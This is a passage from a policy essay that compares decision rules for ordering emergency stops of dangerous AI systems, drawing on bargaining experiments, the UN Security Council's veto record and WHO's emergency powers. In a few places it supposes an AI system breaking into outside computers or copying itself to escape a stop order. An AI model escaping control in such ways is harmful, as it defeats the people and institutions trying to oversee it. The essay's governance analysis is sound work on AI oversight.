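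Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested the argument on 48 Oxford students. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by a tenth each time a proposal failed. Standard theory predicted immediate agreement under both rules, but 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Some of that gap arose because three people agree less often than two. But individuals were also tougher under unanimity. They rejected 64 per cent of offers that roughly matched what they could expect from waiting, compared with 48 per cent under majority rule. A stricter rule can therefore cause more delay than we would predict by assuming that people behave the same way under both rules. Unanimity also protected the weak, because almost everyone received at least 30 per cent of the money, whereas under majority rule proposers often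 gave one player nothing.

Later experiments narrow the finding. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found more delay in larger groups and more under unanimity, but the effect of unanimity was no stronger in the larger groups. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), players could talk, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without a deal. Unanimity led to longer talks and more breakdowns only when the players would receive different amounts if the talks collapsed, as in the payments case, where without a deal the neighbour keeps losing card payments while the company keeps its revenue. In the mathematical model of *Legislative bargaining with private information* (2025), delay and disagreement are more likely under unanimity except in very restrictive conditions, because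 members gain by seeming hard to satisfy. All this evidence concerns dividing a sum of money, and experiments in which students lose a few pounds are a weak guide to how ministers would act during an attack.

Buchanan and Tullock's theory also fits stop orders imperfectly. It assumes that people do not know which side of a future decision they will be on, and Buchanan and Tullock concede that it has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable. The United States and China already know that most advanced systems run on their territory. Unanimity also does not protect everyone when inaction does harm. If the country hosting a system vetoes a stop order, a neighbouring country suffers the harm from a decision it never accepted.

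*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo that groups using majority rule tend to agree too early, when everyone would gain by waiting. A majority of states might similarly shut down an AI system an hour before a review of its logs showed that this was unnecessary, although being able to lift the stop order the same day would limit the damage.

### Veto players

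*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Deadlock becomes more likely as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart, because there are fewer changes that all of them will accept. Tsebelis's example is the European Union, whose governments in practice decided by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced voting by qualified majority. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The governments had also just agreed that they wanted a single market, so the new voting rule was probably not the only reason.

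Some veto players make no difference to the outcome. If one state wants an immediate shutdown and another wants only light restrictions, a state whose preferences lie between theirs will accept any change that both of them accept. Tsebelis says the other two "absorb" it. Adding a moderate fifth state to the four in the payments case would therefore not increase the risk of deadlock, but by the waiting-time formula it would raise the average wait for all the capitals from 50 hours to 55.

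In *Veto Players*, a book published two years later, Tsebelis (2002) takes no position on whether obstacles to change are good, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. When an AI system keeps running until states agree to stop it, every additional veto helps whoever wants it to run. *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, disputes the claim that more veto players prevent governments from adapting to new circumstances. Governments that deal with each other for years can trade a concession now for one later. But they would have to arrange the trade before the emergency, because eight hours is very little time to negotiate it.

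### When a temporary stop is worth its cost

A treaty can choose the number of votes by comparing the cost of a missed danger with the cost of a false stop. For a temporary stop, the expected cost per review is

*chance of danger × chance of a miss × harm + chance of safety × chance of a false stop × cost of stopping*

Suppose that one in twenty of the systems reviewed by the five assessors is dangerous, that missing a danger costs £500 million, and that stopping a safe system for a day costs £10 million. If any two assessors can order a stop, misses cost 0.05 × 0.0067 × 500, or about £0.17 million per review, and false stops cost 0.95 × 0.0226 × 10, or about £0.21 million, for a total of £0.38 million. The total is £2.2 million if one assessor is enough, £1.5 million if three must agree, and £16.8 million if all five must. With these numbers, requiring unanimity costs more than stopping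 every system without consulting the assessors, which would cost £9.5 million per review.

The best number of votes to require depends on the cost of a needless stop. If one cost £1 billion, perhaps because it lasted for months, requiring three assessors would be cheapest. For the same reason, the number of votes needed to stop a system can differ from the number needed to restart it. The formula also leaves out harm that builds up while the assessors work. If each extra vote takes time, including that harm would favour requiring fewer votes.

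Li and Hai tested this kind of rule on their language models. Choosing the threshold by the relative costs of the two errors, instead of always using a majority, reduced losses on new cases by about 13 per cent. Also allowing for shared errors brought the reduction to about 16 per cent. Better evidence might help more than a better threshold. If the five assessors relied on the same data half the time, as in the earlier example, a threshold of two would still be cheapest, but the cost per review would rise from £0.38 million to £2.9 million.

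The total cost also doesn't show who pays. If the neighbour bears all the damage from misses and the host pays for all the false stops, the neighbour would want any one assessor to be able to stop the system, while the host would want all five to agree. Requiring two has the lowest combined cost, but neither government would choose it first. The host might accept it if the others promised to compensate it for false stops, which at these prices would cost them about £0.21 million per review.

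## The Security Council in urgent cases

The UN Security Council is the closest real counterpart to the four governments in the payments case. Its fifteen members can make decisions that bind every UN member state, they often meet in emergencies, and each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Council's eighty-year record provides evidence on matters the calculations above leave out, such as how governments act when an order would harm an ally.

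The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires the Council to act promptly and each of its members to keep a representative at headquarters at all times. The Council can therefore assemble within hours, but what happens after that depends mostly on its members' governments.

### From request to vote

Any state, the General Assembly or the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, can bring a crisis to the Council by asking for a meeting. The Council's president, who changes each month, should then call one within fourteen days, although Binder and Golub note that a president who senses disagreement can hold off. Presidents have called meetings on the day of an attack, but the fourteen-day limit is about forty times the eight hours available in the payments case.

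If a member objects to discussing the matter, the Council votes on whether to adopt the agenda. Adoption requires nine votes, and no permanent member can veto it because the vote is procedural. In July 2005 the Council discussed Zimbabwe although China and Russia had voted against doing so.

Agreeing on a text is harder. According to the United Nations' *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted?*, the sponsor's diplomats circulate a "zero draft" and collect comments, some of which come from ministries at home. A single word can hold up the talks, as "ceasefire" did in a draft on Gaza in December 2023. Once the sponsor has a final text, the UN's staff issue it as a draft "in blue", and the Council usually votes within 24 hours.

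A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour to pass, and none of the permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* records that Resolution 2504 of 2020 passed even though four of the five permanent members abstained.

The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council considers how to settle that dispute peacefully. The rule does not cover coercive measures, and a shutdown order would almost certainly be one, so a host state on the Council could still vote to protect its own company. Members have also largely ignored the rule. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the non-profit Security Council Report, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and describes compliance since 1960 as extremely rare.

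### Why five states have a veto

In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block action, which led to gridlock. The League also suffered because the United States never joined. The UN's designers tried to solve both problems by taking the veto away from most states and keeping it for the few whose participation they considered essential. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on the formula at Yalta in February 1945.

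Smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference later that year. Tom Connally, an American senator, told their delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to admit that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. The great powers argued that enforcement might involve their own armed forces, and that nobody could expect them to take on such a duty because of a decision "in which they had not concurred".

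They also made the bargain very hard to undo. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, must ratify any amendment to the Charter, so each of the five can block the removal of its own veto. If states gave the United States and China vetoes to bring them into an AI treaty, that concession might be just as hard to reverse.

### How long conflicts wait

Binder and Golub measured how long civil conflicts waited to get onto the Council's agenda, a step that must come before any resolution. They followed 276 episodes of conflict that were active after the Cold War, each with at least 25 deaths in a year, until the Council held a formal meeting about the conflict, the fighting died down, or the study period ended on 1 January 2017. Just under 30 per cent of the episodes reached the agenda, and the average wait was just over three years. The Council took up many immediately,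 while some waited more than 27 years. Binder and Golub call the average an underestimate, because they had to treat conflicts still waiting when the study period ended as if they had reached the agenda that day.

Binder and Golub used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. It estimates a hazard rate, which here is the chance that a conflict not yet on the agenda reaches it on a given day. They then calculated how this rate varied with the features of a conflict.

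| Feature of the conflict | Effect on the daily chance of reaching the agenda |
|---|---|
| A permanent member borders the country | 80% lower |
| Permanent members send the country more arms (one standard deviation) | 89% lower |
| One permanent member is the country's ally | 63% lower, but only after six months |
| Two or more permanent members are its allies | About 70% lower |
| 212 more civilian deaths (one standard deviation) | About 67% higher |
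| Four or more elected members are its allies | 214% higher |

An 80 per cent reduction leaves a fifth of the original chance. If the chance is the same every day, as in the waiting-time formula above, the wait for a conflict would therefore grow from one year to five. An 89 per cent reduction would lengthen it to about nine years.

The permanent members have no veto over the agenda, but their interests still slow it down. They can offer elected members favours or threaten to act outside the Council, and the other members know that they can veto any resolution that follows. Even if an AI treaty gave no state a veto, a powerful member with a stake in an AI system could therefore still keep that system from being discussed.

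Elected members behave in much the same way when a war is nearby. When the country at war bordered an elected member, the daily chance was 40 per cent lower, although this result was less robust than the others. When the ten elected members were one standard deviation more politically divided than usual, the daily chance fell by about 35 per cent in most of the models. Division among the five permanent members slowed the Council mainly in the early weeks.

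These are associations, and countries next to Russia or China differ from others in many ways, though the main results held when Binder and Golub controlled for region and type of government. The three-year average is a poor guide to an AI emergency, because civil wars often build up slowly, while a cyberattack that stops card payments would attract attention within hours. The effect of a powerful member's interests seems more likely to apply in an AI emergency too.

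### Vetoes, and drafts that never reach a vote

*Living with the Veto* counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments up to the end of 2025. The first row of this table equals those totals minus the figures for the later periods.

| Period | Drafts vetoed | Vetoes cast | Drafts vetoed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 193 | 233 | 4.4 |
| 1990–2014 | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 2015–2024 | 37 | 47 | 3.7 |
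| 2025 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026, to the end of October | At least 3 | At least 5 | – |

The Cold War figure includes many vetoes unrelated to emergencies. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 60 that blocked applications for UN membership. France and Britain have not used the veto since 1989, so every veto since then has come from Russia, the United States or China.

Members are also agreeing on less. They adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). The share of resolutions passed unanimously fell from 84 per cent between 2014 and 2023 to 65 per cent in 2024, 61 per cent in 2025 and 57 per cent in the first half of 2026.

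The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, shows which measures the Security Council can still adopt. Eleven days later, the Council adopted a resolution condemning Iran's retaliation against other countries in the region. On 7 April it voted on a draft resolution from Bahrain about the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route that Iran had threatened to close. The draft only encouraged states to coordinate defensive measures, such as escorts for merchant ships. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, but China and Russia vetoed it, arguing that it could legitimise force without clear limits and that it ignored the causes of the crisis.

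Another draft, on clearing mines from the strait, had 138 co-sponsors and was in final form by early May. Its sponsors never put it to a vote, because China and Russia had raised concerns and would probably have vetoed it. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto", and nobody has a reliable count of them because they leave few written records. In the first seven months of 2026 the Council did not vote on a single draft about Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar or the Occupied Palestinian Territory. The table therefore understates how often the veto prevents action.

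Deadlock in the Security Council can cause an existing measure to lapse. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft that would have closed the UN's mission in Western Sahara the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then got three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions, so it failed without a veto. The mandate ran out the next day, after 35 years, although neither draft had proposed ending the mission so soon. If a stop order lapsed unless members renewed it, a similar deadlock would allow the AI system to be switched back on.

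### Korea, September 2001 and Libya

The Council can also act very quickly. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and the Council met in New York the same day and called on North Korean forces to withdraw. On 27 June it recommended that UN members help South Korea, with seven votes in favour, the minimum then needed to pass a resolution. The Soviet Union could have vetoed both resolutions, but it had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. US President Harry Truman had announced air and naval support for South Korea earlier on 27 June, so the vote gave international backing to a decision the United States had already made.

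On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, all fifteen members of the Security Council condemned the attacks and recognised the right of self-defence. On 28 September they unanimously ordered every state to freeze terrorists' money. Critics later said the Council had overreached its powers with this order.

Binder and Golub note that in 2011 the Council held a formal meeting on Libya six days after the uprising there became an armed conflict. On 26 February it unanimously imposed an arms embargo. On 17 March, as Muammar Gaddafi's troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, it voted ten to none to authorise force to protect civilians. Russia and China were among the five members that abstained.

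In each case, no permanent member that opposed the measure voted against it. The basic facts were public within hours, so nobody had to wait for a company's logs. At least one permanent member was willing to use its own forces. The Arab League's request for a no-fly zone over Libya made it awkward for outsiders to object on the region's behalf. None of these resolutions required a permanent member to give up anything important on its own territory.

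The Council acted quickly on Libya, but Russia and China came to believe that NATO had used a civilian-protection mandate to overthrow Gaddafi. When they vetoed a draft on Syria that October, Russia's ambassador cited the Libyan experience. By March 2026 Russia had vetoed 18 drafts on Syria, ten of them together with China. Russia had interests in Syria that it had not had in Libya, so Libya cannot explain all those vetoes. But a member that abstains trusts the others to stay within the text, and it may not abstain again if they go further. A host state that had accepted a one-day stop and seen it become a permanent ban would probably be just as wary the next time.

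### Ways round a veto

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, and Russia vetoed a resolution deploring it the next day. On 27 February the Council referred the matter to the General Assembly, in which all UN members have a seat. The referral was procedural, so Russia could not veto it. The Assembly opened an emergency special session on 28 February. On 2 March, five days after the veto, it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw, but Ukraine was still at war in the autumn of 2026.

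The Uniting for Peace procedure dates from 3 November 1950, after the Soviet Union had returned to the Council and deadlocked it over Korea. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting, any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session of the General Assembly, which may meet within 24 hours. A recommendation needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly five. Before using it over Ukraine, the Council had last used it in 1982.

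The Assembly can only make recommendations, so it cannot impose binding sanctions or compel a government to shut down a data centre. Under Uniting for Peace it has recommended military action once, for Korea in February 1951, and scholars disagree about whether that recommendation added anything to the Council's earlier decisions.

The General Assembly has had more success in gathering evidence. In December 2016, after repeated vetoes on Syria in the Security Council, it created a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there. In November 2022 it recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, which the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set up six months later. The Assembly could create a similar body to examine evidence about dangerous AI systems. This body would help governments that lack a neutral source, but it could not force a company to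 hand over its records.

Since April 2022 every veto has also required a debate. Under a rule proposed by Liechtenstein, the Assembly's president must convene a meeting within ten working days, unless an emergency special session is already considering the same situation. The state that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to speak, although up to March 2026 every such state had done so. A veto on 17 September concerned the monitoring of sanctions against Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The debate took place on 1 October, exactly ten working days later (Global Issues, 2026, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*). The Western Sahara veto led to a debate on 10 November, at which the Assembly took no new decision on the territory's status (García, 2026, *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto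 las diferencias*).

Security Council Report finds that the rule has made the Council more transparent but has not reduced the use of the veto. Voluntary restraint has not worked much better. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members suspend their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states now support the idea. France is the only permanent member among them, and when it made the proposal it had not cast a veto for about 25 years.

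### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The Council has held formal meetings on AI since July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Council for safeguards. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure" to constrain AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology.

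Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) calls the United States and China the dominant players in AI development, and both are permanent members. If either were the host in the payments case, it could veto the stop order itself. States could write different rules for a new AI body, but they would need the United States and China to join, as they needed the great powers in 1945, and both would probably demand a veto again. Vetoes may obstruct an AI authority even more than they obstruct the Council, because most wars on the Council's agenda take place outside the permanent members' territory, whereas most orders to stop an advanced AI system would apply inside the United States or China.

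A narrow technical mandate might make agreement easier. The Council has to deal with territory, blame and the use of force, whereas an AI authority might only have to decide whether an operator had lost control of a system, and then order a stop that it could lift the next day. But political disputes have also blocked technical work in the Council. The draft that Russia and China vetoed in September concerned a panel of experts on the Iran sanctions, which the two countries say were never lawfully restored. Members agree on the chairs of the Council's sanctions committees and working groups as a package, so the same dispute had prevented the appointment of any of them by August, the longest delay since records of these appointments began in 1979.

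Deadlock may also reflect real disagreement that no procedure can remove. *Living with the Veto* describes the veto as a safety valve that lets the permanent members restrain one another and so avoid fighting. Even if the Council could have outvoted Russia in February 2022, Russia would hardly have withdrawn its troops. Similarly, a host government that lost a vote on a stop order would still control the police and the power supply around the data centre. By vetoing the order, it would mostly be warning the others that it did not intend to comply.

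This is largely right about orders that the objecting state must carry out itself, but less convincing when others can carry them out. The Soviet Union opposed helping South Korea as strongly in June 1950 as in August, but its seat was empty in June, and the Council could act because American forces did not need Soviet help. The neighbour in the payments case could likewise cut its own network links to the data centre without the host's cooperation, though that would not stop the system from copying itself elsewhere.

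Some vetoes may not express a firm refusal either. Russia, the state that has used the veto most, told the General Assembly in July 2022 that vetoes rarely reflect disagreements of principle and often result from tactical struggles. This account is self-serving, but negotiators can settle tactical disputes with more time and a better draft.

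## Letting the head of a secretariat act first

Negotiators will rarely settle even a tactical dispute in eight hours, so states that expect emergencies this short may prefer to let an official act before they vote. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can already declare a "public health emergency of international concern" without a vote of the member states, and none of them can veto the declaration. In May 2026 the Director-General declared one over Ebola two days after a laboratory had confirmed the outbreak. In 2014 an earlier Director-General with the same power took 138 days to declare one over a closely related virus.

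### From a report to a declaration

The power comes from the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members rewrote in 2005. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, explain that the earlier version covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and let WHO make recommendations only after a state had reported an outbreak. States often did not report outbreaks for fear of losing trade or prestige, so each had a near-veto over action on its own territory.

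The 2005 version covers any threat to international health. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event might be an international emergency. Because the 24 hours start with the assessment, a state that is slow to assess can delay everything that follows. WHO can also draw on unofficial sources, such as online networks of health professionals. If the state declines WHO's help in assessing the danger and the risk is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

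A Director-General who believes there is an emergency must then consult the state where it arose. If the two agree, the Director-General can declare the emergency at once and ask a panel of outside experts, the Emergency Committee, what countries should do about it. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee must also advise on whether there is an emergency at all. The Director-General has to consider its advice but makes the final decision, so a state can delay a declaration but cannot stop it. Even so, 48 hours is much longer than the eight hours that the four governments in the payments case have.

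An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, threatens other countries through the spread of disease and needs a coordinated international response. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients. The lawyer Jasper Finke observes in *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2014) that the soft wording of the criteria for these recommendations leaves the Director-General considerable freedom.

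The recommendations expire automatically after three months, though the Director-General can extend them by up to three months at a time. An expiry date forces a review but does not necessarily end the emergency. The polio emergency began in 2014. Its committee held its 44th meeting in January 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

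Renewals can also come late. WHO published its first recommendations on the 2026 Ebola outbreak on 22 May, the second set on 24 August and the third on 27 November. Unless WHO had extended them, the first two sets lapsed two or three days before their replacements appeared. Travellers would hardly notice such a gap, but an AI system could copy itself if its stop order lapsed for two days.

### Advice that binds nobody

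WHO's recommendations do not bind states. PAHO's *Proposed amendments in accordance with decision WHA75(9)* (2023) records proposals from some members to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of temporary recommendations. The members did not adopt this change, and the German health ministry stresses in *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* that the amendments they did adopt leave the recommendations non-binding.

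Governments use this freedom. When WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020, its committee advised against limiting travel and trade (Devex, *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency*). The next day the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China.

A declaration that binds no state can still have legal effects if others have tied their obligations to it. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts by 2009 to buy vaccines from drug companies if WHO declared an influenza pandemic. WHO's pandemic alert that June directly activated eleven of these agreements, according to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, and the governments had to buy large amounts of vaccine they never used. Companies that rent out computing power could similarly agree to suspend a customer if an international official declared an AI emergency.

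### Six emergencies

The table compares how long WHO took to act in six emergencies. The starting points differ, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Emergency | Clock starts | WHO acts | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | WHO's first global alert, 12 March 2003 | First travel warnings, 2 April 2003 | 21 |
| Influenza | American laboratory identifies the virus, 15 April 2009 | Declaration, 25 April 2009 | 10 |
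| Ebola, West Africa | WHO reports Guinea's outbreak, 23 March 2014 | Declaration, 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | WHO learns of cases in Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | Declaration, 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | Director-General calls a committee, 7 August 2024 | Declaration, 14 August 2024 | 7 |
| Ebola, Central Africa | Congolese laboratory confirms the virus, 15 May 2026 | Declaration, 17 May 2026 | 2 |

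The figure for mpox makes the response look faster than it was, because the disease had been spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for more than a year before the committee met. SARS, a deadly form of pneumonia, had also emerged in China in November 2002, four months before the first global alert.

During the SARS outbreak, WHO warned travellers against visiting parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada, although its members had never given it the authority to do so. It had learned of the outbreak from unofficial sources while the Chinese authorities were denying it. The affected governments protested against the warnings in public but also worked to meet WHO's criteria for lifting them. WHO and its members contained the disease within months, with fewer than a thousand deaths. This gave WHO performance legitimacy, and two years later its members added the matching procedure by writing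 emergency powers into the 2005 Regulations.

WHO had the procedure in 2009 but still lost some of its credibility. The new influenza virus turned out to be no more severe than seasonal flu. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that WHO had quietly removed severity from its website's definition of a pandemic shortly before announcing one. It had also kept secret the names of the committee members advising the Director-General, to protect them from outside pressure. When it published the names in August 2010, critics found that many of the experts had close ties to companies that had profited from the vaccine orders. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe held an inquiry and condemned the lack of transparency. If the names had been public from the start, the declaration might have been just as fast and much easier to defend.

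### Why officials wait

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argued in 2014 that an organisation with emergency powers will be tempted to find more emergencies. WHO's response to Ebola that year suggests that an organisation can also be too reluctant to declare one. WHO waited until August, a delay that a panel it had commissioned later called unjustifiable. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show senior WHO officials worrying in June 2014 that a declaration could anger the affected African countries and damage their economies. Fear of another false alarm, after the criticism of WHO's 2009 declaration, may also have contributed.

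WHO also depends on the affected country for access and samples. In January 2020 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the current Director-General, decided against declaring an emergency over COVID-19. The committee had split after two days of discussion, citing limited information on how severe and transmissible the disease was. There were 25 reported deaths and fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases at the time. Tedros declared the emergency about a week later. FXStreet's *Pandemic remains a public health emergency of international concern* (2020) quotes Tedros as saying that WHO used the intervening days to visit China and win its agreement to an investigation. He also said that other countries still had enough time to respond, as there were 82 cases and no deaths outside China.

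That defence is partly convincing. An independent review found in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the test by the committee's first meeting, but also that many governments did little in the month after the declaration. Declaring the emergency a week earlier might not have made them act any sooner. But an AI emergency could be over in less than a week, too soon to spend that long winning the host's cooperation.

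An official can act even when advisers disagree. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over an earlier outbreak of mpox although nine members of the committee were against it and six in favour. But he did so a month after the committee had first met and advised against a declaration, even though the Regulations had allowed him to overrule it then.

In May 2026 none of these obstacles applied. The governments of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda agreed that there was an emergency, and WHO thanked both for their frankness. Eight of the first 13 samples from Congo had tested positive, and two travellers from there had fallen ill in Uganda's capital. No approved vaccine or treatment existed. The Director-General declared an emergency before convening the committee, which, according to WHO (2026), no Director-General had done before. The committee met two days later and agreed.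 The Regulations had allowed this since they came into force in 2007, nearly nineteen years earlier.

The two-day declaration therefore shows how fast an official can act when the host agrees. The closest precedent for a host that opposes the order, as in the payments case, is SARS, when WHO took three weeks to go from an alert to a travel warning.

The quick declaration of 2026 did not contain the outbreak either. On 17 May WHO knew of ten confirmed cases in the two countries. By 6 June there were 515 in Congo alone, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By 17 November WHO had counted 11,613, including 5,678 deaths. WHO calls insecurity in the area the greatest obstacle to expanding its work, and Tedros noted in May that the virus had been circulating undetected for some time. The epidemic might have been worse without the declaration, but declaring an emergency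 was a small part of ending it.

### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

After COVID-19, WHO's members considered more than 300 proposed changes to the Regulations. They adopted a much shorter set by consensus on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025. The main addition is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when rapid international action is needed against a communicable disease that is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The Director-General must now decide whether each emergency reaches that level, and Tedros decided that the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not.

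The amendments also require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, commit WHO to helping countries obtain medicines and vaccines, and create a mechanism to coordinate funding. They did not change the 48-hour consultation or the Director-General's final say. States that had just lived through a pandemic agreed to more detailed categories of emergency, but would not accept binding orders from WHO during an emergency.

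Amendments to the International Health Regulations apply to every WHO member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) records that the United States rejected these amendments on 18 July 2025. Italy rejected them the same month. The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics* reports that the Trump administration saw them as a violation of American sovereignty, although the recommendations are not binding.

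By then the United States was leaving WHO altogether. President Donald Trump had ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 after a year's notice. The United States had been WHO's largest donor, but its departure did not stop Tedros from declaring the Ebola emergency four months later. An American who had been working in Congo was still among the first confirmed patients.

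The United States' departure from WHO still matters for any authority that rests on consent. An official who expects a powerful member to leave and withdraw its funding has a reason to avoid offending it. WHO could continue tracking Ebola without the United States because the outbreak was elsewhere. If the United States left an AI agreement, the agreement would no longer cover a large share of the systems it was meant to control.

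### Money the official already holds

An official can do more than advise when states have paid into a fund beforehand. Within three days of the 2026 declaration, Tedros had approved a total of $3.9 million from WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies, without needing governments to approve each payment. The head of the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, which covers humanitarian disasters of all kinds, can also approve grants without a vote. The UN announced $10 million from that fund for Haiti the day after the earthquake of 12 January 2010.

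The official can act alone only with money that donors have already given. In June 2026 WHO and its African counterpart asked for $518 million to help African countries prepare for and fight Ebola. The $3.9 million was less than 1 per cent of that, and the rest again depended on governments and other donors.

A similar fund could pay compensation for false stops. If an official could pay the company the next morning, the host government would have less reason to fight the order while the system was still running, though the government could still refuse to comply.

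### An official with power to stop an AI system

If the four governments in the payments case had given an official power to order a one-day stop, the official would have needed a test for when to use it. WHO's history shows how hard such a test is to write. The old Regulations had a very clear one, a list of diseases, but SARS was not on it. Before SARS, negotiators had spent years trying to specify which unknown diseases should count, and had made almost no progress. A treaty on AI could list a few obvious cases, such as a system that has broken into outside computers and has not been stopped by its operator within an hour. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff judged that a test could continue. A rule that named unauthorised internet access as sufficient grounds for a stop would have taken that decision away from them. Unforeseen cases would still need a broader clause and more judgement.

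That judgement should probably not be one person's alone. Using the error rates and costs from the earlier example, leaving the decision to an official no more accurate than one of the five assessors would cost about £5.5 million per review, compared with £0.38 million if any two of the five could order a stop. An official who had five assessors on call, and had to order a stop when any two of them called for one, could keep most of the speed and avoid most of the mistakes. WHO's committee took two days to meet in May 2026, so the assessors would have to be on duty already.

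The official would also need evidence that the host and the company could not withhold. WHO could learn about SARS independently, through unofficial sources, because patients turn up in hospitals that the government does not fully control. Victims of an AI attack can also report it but, like Hugging Face, they may not know whose system is responsible. To identify the system, the official would need direct access to operators' logs, agreed before any emergency. Without that access, the company could veto action, as states could under the old health rules.

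An official who uses the power against a strong member also needs protection from being dismissed for it. In April 2002, at the urging of the United States, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its Director-General, José Bustani, about a year into his second term. The vote was 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post. A single fixed term, with removal only for misconduct that a court has confirmed, would give an AI official better protection. It would also make a reckless or corrupt official harder to remove, which is a reason to keep the one-day limit on the order.

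If the host's police and the company's engineers controlled the machines, even a well-protected official with good evidence could only ask the host to act. To carry out the order alone, the official would need a technical means of cutting off the data centre's computing power or network connection. The host would have to let it be installed in advance, and hackers would have strong reasons to attack it. Because it would be on the host's territory, the host's government could also disconnect it at any time. The other states could at least see that the government had done so if the official could monitor the connection from outside.

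## Decisions that take effect unless members block them

States may be unwilling to let one official order a stop, and unable to count on agreeing in time. They can instead let a measure take effect automatically unless enough of them vote against it by a deadline. A government that has not responded, is undecided or is waiting for evidence then no longer delays the measure.

The treaty must specify who may start the measure, how long members have to object, how many must object to block it, and what happens if nobody responds. Suppose the neighbour in the payments case could demand a one-day stop that would take effect after two hours unless all three other governments objected. The host would object at once. The third government, which wants to see evidence, and the fourth, which cannot assemble its cabinet, would let the stop go ahead by not answering.

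The rule also reverses the effect of a veto. If a measure took effect unless the Security Council passed a resolution against it, a permanent member could ensure that the measure took effect by vetoing that resolution. Under the simplified version of the Council's ordinary rules, 848 of the 32,768 possible voting patterns pass a resolution. Those 848 patterns would block the measure, and the other 31,920, or 97.4 per cent, would let it through.

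Too short a deadline would make the right to object worthless. If duty officers reply after two hours on average, as in the earlier waiting-time example, three governments that all want to object have only a 25 per cent chance of all doing so within two hours. An eight-hour deadline would raise that chance to 95 per cent, but eight hours is the total time available in the payments case.

### Inspections that no state has requested

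The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* gives every member state the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and, at the same time, to the organisation's 41-member Executive Council. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive.

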